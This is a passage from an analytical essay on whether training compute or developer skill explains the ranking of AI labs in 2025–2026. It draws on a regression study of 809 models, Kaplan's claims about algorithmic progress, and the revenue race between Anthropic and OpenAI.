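xAI shows both what compute can do and where it falls short. The company was two years old when it released Grok 4 in July 2025, and the model scored the same as OpenAI's o3, which had come out in April. No small company could have caught up so quickly without a site like Colossus 1. But Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that xAI trained Grok 4 with more than seven times as much computation as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher. By April 2026 xAI's best listed score had risen by only two points, while OpenAI's had risen by 14.

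SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026. This suggests that the chips were worth more to Anthropic, which had more customers than it could serve. The rental does not mean that xAI had given up, because SpaceX kept much of the larger Colossus 2 for itself.

Chinese developers are the strongest evidence against the idea that compute determines how AI companies rank. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Yet Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 in May 2026, about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro six months earlier and four points more than xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta.

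Models with similar scores can differ greatly in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a hundredth of its estimate for Grok 4. V3.2 came out five months after Grok 4 and scored half a point lower. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, DeepSeek used less than a tenth as much compute.

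However, following takes less compute than leading. A developer that is six months behind can use methods that others have tested and published, and train on the output of stronger models. The Chinese models show that a developer can stay close to the leaders with far less compute. None of the Chinese models in these comparisons has taken first place, so they are weaker evidence about how much compute it takes to lead.

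### Separating compute from skill

With hundreds of models instead of five developers, it is possible to estimate the effects of compute and skill separately. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared the models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, using this equation:

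log-odds of a right answer = constant + β × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder.

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The period effect captures methods that the whole field learned over time. The company effect is the "secret sauce", whatever lets one developer consistently get better results from the same compute. The remainder is specific to each model.

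The estimated β is 0.79, so ten times as much training compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Over the whole period, methods shared across the field gave the same benefit as multiplying compute by 7.5.

Compute mattered most for the best models. Mertens and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model at the start of the period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top one at the end:

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
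|---|---|
| About 5,000 times as much training compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 |
| Particular to the model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

(The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The extra compute alone accounts for more than all of the improvement. Mertens and colleagues conclude that scale explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, and that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

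Compute mattered much less for smaller models. The training compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold over the period, which helps explain how Chinese developers keep up. Even within one company, some models were about 40 times as compute-efficient as others.

The study provides little evidence about which of today's leaders is the most skilful. Its coefficients imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used compute roughly 10, 9 and 13 times as efficiently as small developers, but these estimates are very uncertain. The range within one standard error of OpenAI's figure is 1.4 to about 80. Among the larger models from major developers, Meta has the lowest efficiency of the nine companies with an estimate. That fits its reputation, but the sample has only 61 models.

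Most developers of closed models keep their training compute secret, so the study uses outside estimates for those models, including GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5's true training compute were a tenth of the estimate and β stayed the same, compute would still account for about 2.1 of the 2.5 points. The conclusion also held when Mertens and colleagues removed the models with the least reliable estimates.

A bigger limitation is that the study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Nearly all of today's leading models are reasoning models. With the ten in the original data included, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor.

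### Have algorithms overtaken compute?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws that Mertens and colleagues build on. He says that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates have typically been too high.

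Mertens and colleagues used an estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ operations to train, at least 40 times as many as those Claude models. The Claude models are nonetheless much better. A reply to backslashN on LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) points out that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. The record-setting Fable 5.2 could be one of them.

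A training run of 10²⁶ operations is no longer large for any of the five developers. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of its rated 8-bit speed could finish one in about 15 days. That cluster has a twelfth of the compute Anthropic was using in December 2025. If runs of this size can advance the frontier, the ability to carry out one very large run cannot explain what separates the leaders.

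Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with the claim about algorithms, because developers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A regression like the one by Mertens and colleagues includes only the compute used to train each model. If a company used its large fleet of chips to test a thousand ideas and found a better method, the benefit would appear in the regression as skill rather than compute.

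The regression could also make the opposite error and overestimate the effect of compute, because it assumes that a new method helps equally in training runs of every size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small runs and a lot in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. The regression would attribute some of that benefit to compute. Davidson thinks the distortion is small when companies measure progress every few months, but Mertens and colleagues compare models more than a year apart with a 5,000-fold difference in compute.

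A dispute about Anthropic shows that these causes are hard to separate even with inside access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Tadepalli reports that METR estimated AI caused 80% of the acceleration over the past year, but argues that the true share is below half once growth in research compute is included. In Greenblatt's model, compute is responsible for 45% of the acceleration if labour and compute grow by the same factor.

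Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from a published figure. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question because Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Good models also buy compute

Developers with more compute could have better models because good models earn the money to buy compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a "compute feedback loop" in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute improves the AI.

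Anthropic's recent history fits this well. Its annual revenue rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, just after it released Claude Opus 4.5. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became useful enough around then to cause a surge in sales. The rate passed $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. Anthropic signed its largest new compute agreements from April onwards, so much of its revenue growth came before it received the chips from those agreements.

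Opus 4.5 was five points behind OpenAI's best model on the ECI, so a high overall score did not bring in Anthropic's customers. Anthropic's strength was in software. Even in the autumn, when GPT-6 Astra led the overall index, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering by 167 to 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

Meta paid for its chips mainly with advertising income, and xAI with investors' money, rather than by selling models. If compute reliably produced a lead, both companies should have moved ahead as their fleets grew. Both got close to the leaders, but neither has stayed in front. This suggests that companies with better models tend to have more compute partly because those models earn revenue that pays for it, though two companies are too few to show how large this effect is.

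In the April 2026 memo that compared its capacity with Anthropic's, OpenAI told investors that its lead in compute would be decisive. Kim reported that the subject line was "Compute is the ballgame". OpenAI wrote that "scale is now a real differentiator" and that its capacity growth was "materially ahead and widening". It argued that a developer short of compute would struggle to improve its products and serve its customers, while OpenAI could offer its tools to hundreds of millions of people. Kim agreed, adding that Claude often stopped working because of heavy demand. Investors seemed less sure, since Axios had reported a few days earlier that demand for OpenAI's shares was falling, partly because Anthropic had spent more carefully.

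Anthropic did run short, and had to rent chips from SpaceX at what appears to be a high price. But the shortage did not stop its growth. By August OpenAI's annual revenue rate was just over $40 billion, well below Anthropic's. (Anthropic counts sales through other companies' clouds at full price, so the true gap is somewhat smaller.)

The lead in model quality changed hands several times after the memo. In June, Claude Fable 5 put Anthropic ahead on the ECI by one point, its first lead since June 2024, ProPakistani reported. Another set of Epoch AI's scores puts GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead of Fable 5. OpenAI then took first place with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 tied it in October, and Fable 5.2 moved five points ahead in November.

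OpenAI correctly predicted that compute would limit what Anthropic could sell, but the gap in capacity did not keep widening as it expected, because Anthropic's revenue let it buy compute faster than OpenAI had estimated. If outside forecasts of 5–6 gigawatts for each company at the end of 2026 are right, neither will start 2027 with a clear advantage in compute.
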